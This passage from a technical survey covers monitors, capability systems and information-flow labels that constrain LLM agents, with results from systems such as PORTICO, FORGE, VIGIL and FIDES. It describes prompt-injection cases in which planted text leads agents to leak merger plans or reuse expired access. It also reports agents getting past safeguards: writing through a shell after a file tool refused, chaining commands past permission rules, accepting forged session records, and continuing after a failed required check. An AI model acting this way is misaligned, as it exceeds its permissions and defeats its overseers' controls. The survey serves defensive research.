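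Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a task to add an optional timeout setting to a program. The change starts in `src/api.py` and must extend to `src/serialization.py`. At first, the agent can use only the first file, its tests and the command that runs them. It tries to read some packaging notes, and the monitor blocks the request because no rule covers them. It then requests the serialization file, which the contract lists, and receives handles for reading and writing it. The agent makes the change and the tests pass, so the monitor closes the grant. When the agent tries to use a handle again, the monitor rejects the call.

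The monitor runs the tests itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's report of the result. It also accepts a signal from the program that manages the workflow, a change of phase, or an authenticated instruction from a person. A statement by the model that the subgoal is complete has no effect on the grant, so injecting such a statement can't extend or reopen it. The agent can keep the tests failing, deliberately or not, but the contract in this example also ends the grant when the phase changes. To use the file again after that, the agent needs a new grant based on a new trusted event, such as a person's approval.

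### Results and costs of PORTICO

Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of revocation by building a second system that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. In one test, the agent tried to reread a file after the grant had closed. In another, prepared scripts tried to write through an old handle without a model. In a third, a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, received a planted instruction to reuse a handle for writing files, changing version-control data or sending network requests.

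| Outcome | PORTICO | Same grants, never revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed in the rereading test | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Later reuse permitted | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Scripted writes through old handles carried out | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Live model's actions through old handles carried out | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Revocation worked as designed in these tests, and the agent still finished its task in the first one. The results don't show how often an agent would misuse old access, because the tests made the agent try. The tests are also very small, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs of the same episode as checks of reproducibility, not as independent samples.

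A third system showed the agent a wider choice of actions but checked handles as PORTICO did. It also carried out none of the live model's six actions. The protection therefore comes from checking the handle when the agent uses it, not from hiding options. Hiding options may reduce forbidden attempts, but the evidence is mixed. In one set of runs, PORTICO blocked 67 attempts and the wider system blocked 84, while in another PORTICO blocked 48 and the wider system blocked 39.

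Narrow grants can prevent an agent from finishing. In a larger test with 185 runs, the agent completed the task in 161 (87%) under PORTICO, 180 (97%) with a fixed list of allowed tools, and 21% when it had only its initial access and couldn't request more. Every PORTICO run stayed in scope, compared with 92% of runs with the fixed list. Part of that advantage is built into the test, because the same contract set both the monitor's rules and the scoring standard.

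Qwen3-Coder finished all 14 tasks from real software projects and stayed in scope, both under PORTICO and with full access. This test therefore shows that PORTICO works on real projects, but not that it improves safety. Revocation led to more failures in additional tests that paired real-project contracts with several models and configurations. PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations, while a system that kept access open for the whole task succeeded in all 42. Some contracts closed grants too early or offered no trusted way to reopen them, and some agents didn't ask for a new grant. These failures are easier to notice than unused access that stays open, because they leave the task unfinished.

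Like *Trident*'s bounds, PORTICO's guarantees depend on a monitor that checks every call and on accurate tool descriptions. They also depend on a correct contract. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately added a rule for the wrong file, the monitor allowed the violation. The study didn't measure how long people take to write or review contracts. The tested system handled requests one at a time. If calls can overlap, the monitor has to check the handle again immediately before each call takes effect. Revocation stops the agent from reading a file again, but it doesn't remove what the agent has already read from the model's context.

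### Checking authority before the code runs

Some agents write short programs that combine several tool calls. The programming language can then check the whole program before any of it runs. A monitor that checks calls one by one may let the agent complete two steps of a plan before refusing the third.

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) limit an agent's authority using Scala 3, a programming language with an experimental feature called capture checking. A type normally states what kind of value something is, such as a number or a piece of text. Capture checking adds a list of the capabilities that the value can use. The compiler rejects a program that uses a capability its types don't declare. Their system, TACIT, also bans language features that would let a program hide or forge capabilities.

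The same check can limit how long access lasts. In TACIT, a program gets access to a directory only inside a marked block of code, and the access ends with the block. A program might try to keep its access by returning a function that reads a file later. The function's type would have to list the file capability, which doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program. However, the agent's own code opens the block and can open another one later, so the end of a block shows only that a piece of code has finished. PORTICO instead waits for a trusted sign that the subtask has finished.

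TACIT can also keep secrets away from the agent. It wraps secret files so that the agent's code can process their contents only with functions that have no capabilities, and therefore no way to send the data anywhere. A separate trusted model can read the text and return a wrapped summary. Odersky and colleagues tested this with two models in 131 trials each. Of these, 120 combined ordinary tasks with injections, and 11 were direct requests for secrets. Neither model leaked anything when the secrets were wrapped. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The trials did not test whether access ended on time.

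Writing Scala did little harm to the agents' performance. On a simulated customer service benchmark, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On a benchmark of real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. The compiler rejected at most 8% of the programs in the customer service tests, and the agents usually fixed them in one or two attempts.

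TACIT takes more work to set up. Its shared part is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each customer service domain needed a few hundred more to describe its tools. The compiler can't check what an external command does once a program has started it, so Odersky and colleagues recommend a short list of allowed commands and a sandbox. TACIT also doesn't stop a program from leaking information through its running time. An agent could give a sub-agent a subset of its own capabilities and have the compiler reject any code that uses others, but the researchers haven't yet evaluated this.

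*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies the idea to the whole application, including the code that developers write around the agent. Its system, ELBA, uses Haskell, a language whose types show what effects a program can have. If the developer asks for a program that returns a number and has no effects, the type checker rejects any answer that also deletes files. The agent sees the error and tries again. Its code can call sub-agents, which must follow the same policy or a stricter one.

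ELBA can also represent access to a directory as a capability. The agent can narrow it to a subdirectory or a single file and pass the narrower capability to a sub-agent, but it can't turn an arbitrary file name into a capability. Some checks still happen while the program runs, because a path inside the directory may be a shortcut to somewhere else. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with rules that search the text of a command for forbidden patterns. In March 2026, a fault in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code let commands bypass its permission rules when they were joined together, because Claude Code compared only the first one with its list of forbidden commands.

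Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's messaging tasks with four models. The policy reduced an agent's authority to the level of the least trusted source it had read, using labels that the system checked at runtime. Every attack initially failed, even without the policy. The researchers then simulated a worst case by replacing a sub-agent's instructions with the attacker's whenever it read an injection. Under these conditions, between 114 and 310 of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded without the policy, and none succeeded with it. But the policy also blocked legitimate work, reducing the number of tasks completed under attack from 494–558 out of 735 to 294–351, depending on the model.

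## Putting a monitor in the path of every action

When PORTICO rejects an expired handle, it blocks access to the file only if the agent has no other way to open it. A monitor's position determines which actions can bypass it and how much information it can collect about the rest.

### Where a monitor can sit

| Position | Information available there | What can pass around it |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, as written rules | Everything the model reads | Any action the model takes despite the rules |
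| In the agent framework | Messages, earlier results, sub-agents and the proposed call | Web requests and file changes that a tool's own code makes |
| At tool dispatch, the function that starts each tool | The tool's name and arguments | Whatever a script or shell command does once it has started |
| In a gateway before remote tools | Requests to those tools and their replies | Local tools, the command line and direct connections to the same service |
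| At the operating-system and network boundary | Files opened, programs started and connections made | Harmful content sent over a permitted connection |

Rules in the prompt are not really a monitor, because nothing checks whether the model follows them. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) rated common defences on Anderson's three requirements, and prompt rules met none. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model. They told it not to leak confidential data, then had it read a document containing a claim that a compliance audit required the company's merger plans. The model emailed the plans to the attacker in all five trials. With a monitor outside the model, none of the emails went out.

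That monitor, FORGE, works in the framework and at tool dispatch. It also intercepts calls to two common Python libraries for web requests, because a tool's code might use them without making another tool call. Code that opens a raw network connection still bypasses it.

A gateway suits tools that run on other machines, since it can hold a request until a policy check has finished. It protects a service only if the agent has no other credentials for that service. A monitor in the operating system is harder to avoid, because every local program needs the operating system to open a file or a connection. But it has little information about what an action means. As David and colleagues point out, a check in the core of the operating system can't distinguish between kinds of web request inside an encrypted connection, so reading a page looks the same as submitting a form. A builder can have the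 operating system block every route except the one through a more detailed monitor.

### One call through a Datalog monitor

FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a database query language in which rules derive new facts from existing ones. On a finite set of facts, evaluation always ends and gives a single result, so the monitor can't get stuck on a decision. One of the rules is:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

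The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". FORGE denies action *a* if it sends something outside the organisation, untrusted input may have influenced it, and it may carry sensitive data. Further rules define the last two conditions. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so taint spreads through any number of steps. Sensitivity spreads the same way.

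Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document from a vendor, and the document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. FORGE records each message, tool call and result as an event:

| Event | What happened | Fact for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for the summary | |
| 2 | The agent calls the file tool on the vendor's document | |
| 3 | The tool returns the document | Untrusted input |
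| 4 | The agent calls the file tool on an internal file | |
| 5 | The tool returns the file | Sensitive input |
| 6 | The agent proposes an email to the outside address | External send |

Before the mail tool runs, FORGE pauses event 6 and builds an action descriptor, which contains the type of action, its arguments (such as the recipient and body), and the model's message that led to it. FORGE also validates the credentials behind the call to establish whom the agent is acting for.

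Next, the monitor consults a graph that links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Nobody can tell which part of the input a model used, so FORGE links each of the model's messages to everything in the history the model received. Event 6 therefore depends on events 3 and 5. The monitor waits until the graph includes everything that event 6 depends on, then gives these facts to the Datalog engine. The engine derives that event 6 is tainted and may carry a secret, so the rule produces a denial.

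A denial overrides any rule that would allow the action. If no rule allows or denies it, FORGE uses the operator's chosen default. Here FORGE blocks the email, so the mail tool never runs. The agent receives a message that the email would have sent out sensitive data under the influence of untrusted input, with advice not to email external addresses. FORGE would also block a harmless external email at this point, because the model's history would still contain both documents.

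The returned message often lets the agent finish its task in a permitted way. In one test, agents had to get a supervisor's approval before consulting a US drug database. Over 15 trials, they made 40 unapproved requests without FORGE and none with it, because after each refusal the agent asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both cases, and the average trial took 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 without it.

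On AgentDojo, FORGE's main policy reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 14.1% to 0.9%. Both figures include a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each tool result. The rate under FORGE was 0.2% when counting only attacks that had an effect, and these involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. It was only 33.2% when the same monitor enforced a stricter policy that refused any consequential call once the agent had read untrusted text. The drop in completed tasks therefore came mainly from the policy. In separate customer-service tests, the monitor's median decision took less than a millisecond.

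A Datalog fact is either true or false, but a classifier that supplies one may be only fairly sure of it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives the example of two messages that may refer to a confidential client, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that treats anything below 0.5 as false ignores both and lets the agent send them to an outside service. Yet the probability that at least one refers to the client could be as high as 0.70. The paper's method calculates an upper bound on the risk of the whole action without assuming that the classifier's errors are independent. It does assume that an attacker can't make those errors more likely, which is doubtful if the attacker can write the text that the classifier reads.

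### What a monitor can enforce in principle

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce if it only observes a program's steps and stops the program before a violation. Such a monitor has information only about the current run so far, so it has to judge that run without comparing it with others. It can't allow a violation in the hope that a later step will correct it, because the program might end first. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

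Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Formally, a set Γ of acceptable runs is a safety property if every run σ outside Γ has a finite beginning σ[..*i*] that no continuation τ can repair:

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ for every τ

Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in a state that permits everything and moves to the second when the program first reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so the program can continue with other work, but the monitor stops it if it tries to send a message.

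"The agent eventually pays every invoice" is not a safety property, because an unpaid invoice could always be paid later. Adding a deadline makes it one, because a missed deadline is a definite violation. But a monitor that works by stopping the agent still cannot enforce the deadline, since stopping the agent does not pay the invoice. Schneider notes that this kind of monitor cannot enforce every safety property.

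A monitor cannot enforce information-flow policies exactly, for a different reason. If an agent emails the word "yes", whether this reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and the actual run does not show that. A monitor can prevent the leak with a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending anything after reading the secret, but this also blocks harmless messages. FORGE's rule about tainted and sensitive data has this trade-off.

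*More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002) describes monitors that can suppress a single action or insert one of their own, as well as stop a run. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extend the analysis of these monitors, called "edit automata", to programs that may run forever. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy.

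Suppose a company requires a ledger entry for every payment, and the agent normally pays first. A monitor that can only stop the run has to refuse the payment, because the run might end before the agent makes the entry. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent proposes the entry, then release both. It can enforce every safety property and also some policies that a run may break temporarily, as long as the run keeps returning to compliance. Ligatti and colleagues call these infinite renewal properties.

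Holding an action back is harder with an agent than in the theory, because the agent may need the bank's confirmation number to write the ledger entry. Inserting an action is sometimes more practical. The calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues studied had to email attendees after moving a meeting, and a monitor with its own access to the mail tool could send a standard notice. Most monitors for agents, including FORGE, refuse only the disallowed call and let the agent continue. David and colleagues also use such a monitor, but only to enforce safety properties.

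### A rule about order

"No publication before review" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by examining the publication call alone. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, present a monitor for such rules. It is meant for agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. VIGIL converts each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and an output. Its precedence form, `prec`, allows one kind of event only after another. In simplified notation, the rule is:

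`prec(publish x, review x)`

The shared *x* means that the agent must publish the same file that someone reviewed. For every publication event *e*, the rule requires:

publish(*e*) ⇒ there is an earlier *e*′ such that review(*e*′) and file(*e*′) = file(*e*)

Suppose a reviewer approves `summary.pdf` and the agent then tries to publish `full-report.pdf`. VIGIL gives the record of events and the requirement to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Publishing `full-report.pdf` requires an earlier review of that file, but the record contains only a review of `summary.pdf`. The statements contradict each other, so VIGIL blocks the call. The solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that conflicts with the record, which identifies the publication as the call at fault. VIGIL queries the solver once for each rule.

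The rule still has gaps. A review that rejected the file would satisfy it unless the rule also required an approval in the review's output. The agent could also edit the file after the review and publish the new version under the same name. VIGIL has another form of rule, `until`, which can forbid publication after an edit until the file is reviewed again. Palumbo and colleagues enforce a similar rule with FORGE, which blocks a coding agent from publishing code until a security scan has covered every edit. In their demonstration, the agent wrote a search function that was vulnerable to SQL injection. The required scan found the flaw, and the agent fixed it before publishing.

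Li, Chen and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a skill's rules. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, which check each call as the agent proposes it, and with Claude Opus 4.6, which judged each run as a whole.

| System | Violations found, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 | 5 |

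VIGIL's advantage over Claude largely disappeared on 629 AgentDojo runs, where a single call often reveals the violation. VIGIL scored 94.2% and Claude 94.1% on F1, a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms. VIGIL therefore helps mainly with rules that connect several steps.

One of the missed violations happened inside a script. The rules required an integrity check between creating an archive and deleting the original file, but the script did both in a single tool call, so neither step appeared in the record. One false alarm came from the translation of the written rules. The translation dropped the word "bulk" from a restriction on bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged the move of a single event.

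Checking the rules took 0.27 seconds per run on average. The whole process took 4.38 seconds, mostly because a language model drafted the rules from the skill's documentation. The model also used names and values from the recorded run, some of which an attacker might control. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest storing the finished rules for each skill to save time. This would also let a person review them before the agent reads anything untrusted.

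VIGIL also raised 44 alerts in 216 runs of skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. One Databricks skill required the agent to stop if a command-line program was missing or older than a certain version. The agent's version check failed, but the agent continued. In these runs, the external programs were replaced with stand-ins that only logged commands, so VIGIL identified the calls it would have blocked but had no real effects to stop.

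### Tests of three coding agents

VIGIL's missed archive violation shows that a permitted tool can hide an action. Li, Huang and colleagues looked for a related problem in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three command-line coding agents. They listed 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for an equivalent of each in the agents. They then ran 13 experiments covering 25 of these mechanisms, chosen because documentation could not show whether code or only the model's instructions enforced a limit. The results matched their expectations for 16 mechanisms, refined their assessment of seven and changed their verdict on two.

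All three agents ran in isolated containers with the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, which showed whether the surrounding program would block an action regardless of what the model chose. In the other runs, the model chose the tool calls itself.

In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, but its shell could still write there because the limit applied to the file tool rather than to the whole agent. The model wrote the file through the shell in all five of its runs, four times after the file tool had refused. Shells are not always this unrestricted, since Codex CLI's more restrictive modes use an operating-system sandbox and Claude Code's use an approval prompt.

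The network test shows that an agent can behave safely even when nothing enforces a boundary. The web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which machine they were contacting, but a shell command could reach an internal machine under all three agents. When the model chose the actions, Codex CLI contacted the machine in all five runs, Gemini CLI in one and Claude Code in none. Claude Code would have allowed the connection, but its model never attempted it.

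Other protections also depended on the model. Any process could read secrets stored in another process's settings if both ran under the same user account. When asked for such a secret, the model printed it in all five Codex CLI runs and four of five Claude Code runs, but masked it in every Gemini CLI run. Most file-writing tools had no check against overwriting someone else's recent change. The model usually avoided this by rereading the file first, and no change was lost in 99 valid runs.

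The tests also exposed a problem for rules that depend on earlier events. All three agents accepted a forged entry in a saved session as a genuine message from the user, and Claude Code and Codex CLI could alter their own session records in bypass mode. A monitor that checked such a record for a review could find one that never happened, so the record of events has to be stored where the agent can't write to it.

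Claude Code and Codex CLI can use a language model to approve actions. In ten tests where that model failed to give a usable answer, both programs blocked the action, although this could take up to three minutes. Like the reviewing model in *ToolFence*, the approving model reads text from an agent that an attacker may have influenced. Li, Huang and colleagues did not test whether this text could mislead it. Their experiments tested whether a boundary exists and did not measure how often attacks succeed, and five runs per test could easily miss a rare exception. They judged most of the other 91 mechanisms by analysing documentation and design.

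### What a soundness proof depends on

David and colleagues use a monitor to enforce their alignment contracts. They prove that, for any finite sequence of effects an agent proposes, the effects the monitor allows together satisfy the contract.

The proof goes through the proposed effects one at a time. Before the first, the monitor has allowed nothing, so the record is empty and satisfies the contract. Suppose the record satisfies the contract after some number of proposals. If the monitor refuses the next effect, the record stays the same. If it allows the effect, it has already checked the effect's target, type, cost and declared disclosures against the contract and the record, so the longer record also satisfies the contract. By induction, the record satisfies the contract after any finite sequence of proposals. The proof requires no assumptions about the agent. It was also checked in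 Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

The theorem applies to a real system only if every effect passes through the monitor, a requirement called complete mediation. An effect that bypasses the monitor is not part of *P*, so the theorem does not cover it. Complete mediation is harder to guarantee when an agent adds new tools as it works. David and colleagues show that, if the tools can run arbitrary programs, no general procedure can determine in advance whether a tool will ever attempt a forbidden effect. Such a procedure could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. The monitor can still check each effect as it arises if new tools run in a sandbox whose only way out is through the monitor.

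The monitor also has to classify each effect correctly. The contract for testing a client's websites allows requests that read a page but not requests that submit data. If the monitor works from encrypted traffic and records every connection as a read, the agent can submit data and the record will still satisfy the contract. David and colleagues therefore place the check in the tool or a web proxy, where the type of request is visible. The Claude Code fault with joined commands was a similar mistake.

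Even a correct reading of an action misses anything that the model of its effects leaves out. For a web request, this contract records the destination, port, method and size, but not the rest of the address or the content. An agent could put a password in the address of an ordinary page request to a permitted site, and the monitor would allow it unless the tool had declared that the request disclosed a password.

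## Labelling data and checking the labels before each action

A monitor could catch the password in the web address without relying on the tool to declare it if the password had a label marking it as secret and that label followed it into every request it might influence. In this approach, called information-flow control, software labels data at its source, works out a label for everything derived from that data, and checks the labels before each tool call. FORGE's facts about tainted and sensitive events are a simple version of it.

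In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe a fuller version, Microsoft's FIDES. They assume that the principal's request, the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. They also assume that an attacker can write some of the material that tools retrieve, such as web pages and emails, and can observe the effects of some tool calls.

### Labels and how they combine

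FIDES gives each piece of data a confidentiality label, which limits who may read it, and an integrity label, which records who may have influenced it. *SPA* (2026) traces these labels to two older security models. The Bell-LaPadula model keeps sensitive data from unauthorised readers, and the Biba model keeps unreliable data from influencing actions that need reliable data. In the simplest version, data is labelled public or secret, and trusted or untrusted.

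The labels form a lattice, a structure that Dorothy Denning applied to information flow in 1976. In a lattice, *A* ⊑ *B* means that data labelled *A* may flow to a place labelled *B*. Public data may flow to a secret file, for example, but secret data may not flow to a public one. Any two labels also have a join, written *A* ⊔ *B*, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Joins determine the label of combined data. If an agent merges a public web page with an internal report, the result is

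(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret)

One of the original labels is stricter about trust and the other about secrecy, so the merged text's label has to combine the stricter part of each.

Labels can also list people. A confidentiality label is then the set of people who may read the data, and an integrity label is the set of people who may have written it. Only someone who may read both sources may read a combination of them, but anyone who wrote to either source may have influenced it:

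readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*x* and *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies the first of these rules to a case with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't yet authorised to know them. The agent reads both emails and then drafts a reply to Marco. The draft's permitted readers are

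{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the set, so the agent can't send him the draft without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send the reply on its own.

Like FORGE, this check can stop a harmless message because it doesn't examine the draft's content. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) adds a language model that compares the outgoing text with every record that may have influenced it, looking for paraphrases and coded references. This could let harmless messages through, but the decision would then depend on a model's judgement.

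### From the source to the tool call

Like FORGE, FIDES assumes that everything in a model's input may have influenced its response. If the input consists of messages *m*₁ to *m_k* and a list of tools, the response gets the label

ℓ(response) = ℓ(*m*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*m_k*) ⊔ ℓ(tools)

When the response is a tool call, the choice of tool and the arguments each carry a label. The result of calling tool *f* with arguments *a*₁ to *a_n* gets the label

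ℓ(result) = ℓ(*f*) ⊔ ℓ(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*a_n*) ⊔ ℓ(data read)

FIDES gives the same label to any stored data that the tool may have changed, so an agent can't remove a secret's label by saving the secret to a file and reading it back.

Before it runs a tool, FIDES checks the labels against the tool's policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- **Consequential actions need a trusted context.** The agent may make a payment, for example, only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted.
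- **Data may go only to permitted readers.** Everyone who will receive an argument must be in its set of readers. For an email these are the recipients, and for a chat message they are the members of the channel.

With only the policy on readers, a prompt injection could still make the agent send a message, but only to people who were already allowed to read its contents. The policy on trusted context stops the injection from triggering the message, but lets the agent share a secret if the user's request led it to do so. Security researchers call this robust declassification, because an attacker can't cause the secret's release. A tool subject to both policies can send data only if the context is trusted and every recipient is allowed to read the data.

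Microsoft's sample policy for posting in a Teams channel allows a message if either the context is trusted or every member of the channel is allowed to read the content. It looks up the members only when the context is untrusted. If some of them are not allowed to read the content, it asks the user and lists those people. The user therefore gets a question only when untrusted material may have prompted a message that would reveal information to someone without access to it.

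### Why one untrusted page taints everything after it

The harness sends the model the whole history at each step, so the label on the model's input can only become stricter as the agent reads more. Suppose the agent that pays the three invoices first opens an email from a supplier to check a delivery date. The email is untrusted, so every later response from the model is untrusted too. The agent can no longer make any of the payments, even with bank details from the supplier register, because the email is still in the model's input when it chooses to pay.

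*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result label explosion, in which every piece of data eventually carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. One proposed remedy is a label that estimates how much information came from each source. Another is a narrower taint for material with a verified author, such as signed documentation. Costa and colleagues mention a method that identifies which messages influenced a response and regenerates it from those messages alone, so that it needs only their labels. FIDES tries to keep untrusted data out of the planner's input instead of using any of these methods.

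### Variables, a quarantined model and short answers

If part of a tool's result would make the label on the planner's context stricter, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner still sees the rest. In a list of emails, for example, it might be able to read the dates but not the subjects or the text.

Some tasks don't require the planner to read the hidden data. For example, if a user asks an agent to send the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack, the mail tool returns the name `#read_emails_0`, and the planner uses this name as the message in its next call. FIDES replaces the name with the emails and their labels, then checks the policy. The message is untrusted, but the planner chose the tool and the recipient without reading it, so a policy that requires only those two to be trusted allows the call.

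If the user wants a summary instead, some model has to read the emails. FIDES uses the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly, which is left to a quarantined model with no tools. The privileged model gives the quarantined model a question and a variable, and the answer goes into a new variable that the privileged model can pass on without reading.

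An instruction hidden in an email can't make the quarantined model forward the mailbox, because the model has no way to do so. The instruction can still corrupt the summary, for instance by making it empty. A policy requiring the message itself to be trusted would prevent this, but would also block every summary of an untrusted email. Labels also permit a looser arrangement than the dual-LLM pattern. In ELBA, Zhou and colleagues let a sub-agent that reads untrusted data keep its tools, because the labels restrict how it can use them afterwards.

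A third kind of task requires the planner to learn something from the data. Suppose a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner has to know whether a request exists, but it doesn't have to read the emails. FIDES can use constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a given format, to make the quarantined model answer yes or no. The planner reads the answer, and if it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool.

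A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. That leaves little room for an instruction. FIDES adds the type of the answer to its label, with the types in this order:

yes or no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer for a consequential action but refuse untrusted free text. An attacker could still make the agent create a false meeting with false details, because the task lets emails decide both whether to create a meeting and what its details are. The limit on information also applies to each answer separately, so 20 yes-or-no answers can pass on 20 bits.

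### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. Because these models are now old, the results show how the planner designs compare but not how many tasks a current agent would complete. The attack used in the security tests named the agent's tools and specified which ones to call.

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES. FIDES hid the injections in variables, but without policy checks the planner could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With policy checks, none succeeded against either planner. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected and rejected them. They did not count an attack if the monitor blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack only changed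 the wording of some text without affecting the agent's plan or confidentiality.

The labels make this test easier than a real deployment. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's injections used it, but a developer has no list of future attacks. The result shows that the checks work when the labels cover every place an attacker can write.

The policies were expensive for the ordinary planner. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

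| Tasks | Ordinary planner, no policy | Ordinary planner with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Under the policies, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner on average. It did worse in travel because the policy let many tools run in an untrusted context, which made hiding the data less useful, and because GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. With the stronger o1, FIDES's score in travel rose from 41% to 68%, and its average advantage over the ordinary planner rose to 16 points.

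Some of the lost tasks would still fail with a better model. In 44% of banking tasks and 43% of messaging tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on what the data contains, compared with 5% of office tasks. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy blocks the resulting payment because the file is untrusted. The tests didn't use short constrained answers, which might have let the agent complete some of these tasks.

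One task succeeded for the wrong reason. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' subject lines, so the agent judged a transaction suspicious only because its amount was large, and changed the password. The change broke no policy because the amounts were trusted data, but the agent had made a consequential decision without the relevant information.

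### What an agent can reveal by its choice of action

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. To define it, let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, written *d*₁ =_L *d*₂. Let *g* be the combined effect of a particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that this sequence have the same public effects on both versions:

*d*₁ =_L *d*₂ ⇒ *g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂)

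The sequence *g* is the same on both sides, so the definition ignores anything an observer could learn from which sequence the agent chose. Suppose an agent reads a confidential sales report and, only if sales have fallen, calls a tool that takes down the company's public hiring page. The tool has no arguments, so the policy on readers has nothing to check. If the report is trusted, the policy on consequential actions also allows the call. Anyone who watches the hiring page can then infer that sales have fallen. This is an implicit flow, because the information passes through the agent's decision rather than through copied data.

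Noninterference also rules out implicit flows, by requiring that the public effects of the whole run be the same whatever the secrets are. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive for FIDES, because after any tool call that might read a secret, the agent could no longer call a tool that might change public data. Explicit secrecy is a common compromise in practice, and TaintDroid, which tracked private data on smartphones, also adopted it. Explicit secrecy does not cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages either.

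### What a stronger guarantee requires

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a form of noninterference for LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value in LLMbda has a label. The system also keeps a program-counter label, which records the data that influenced the decisions leading to the current step. An action taken only because of a secret therefore counts as secret, even if it contains no secret data.

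Even a tracker that follows decisions can miss a leak if it examines only the code that runs. The following program is based on an example that Fenton published in 1974:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

Suppose the balance is secret, and the tracker marks a variable as secret when a decision based on a secret changes it. If the balance is above the threshold, the third line changes `tmp` to false and marks it as secret. The program skips the assignment on the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is below the threshold, `tmp` stays true and public. The fourth line then changes `rich` to false, but `rich` stays public, and no email goes out. The tracker never marks `rich` as secret, yet its value reveals whether the balance is above the threshold.

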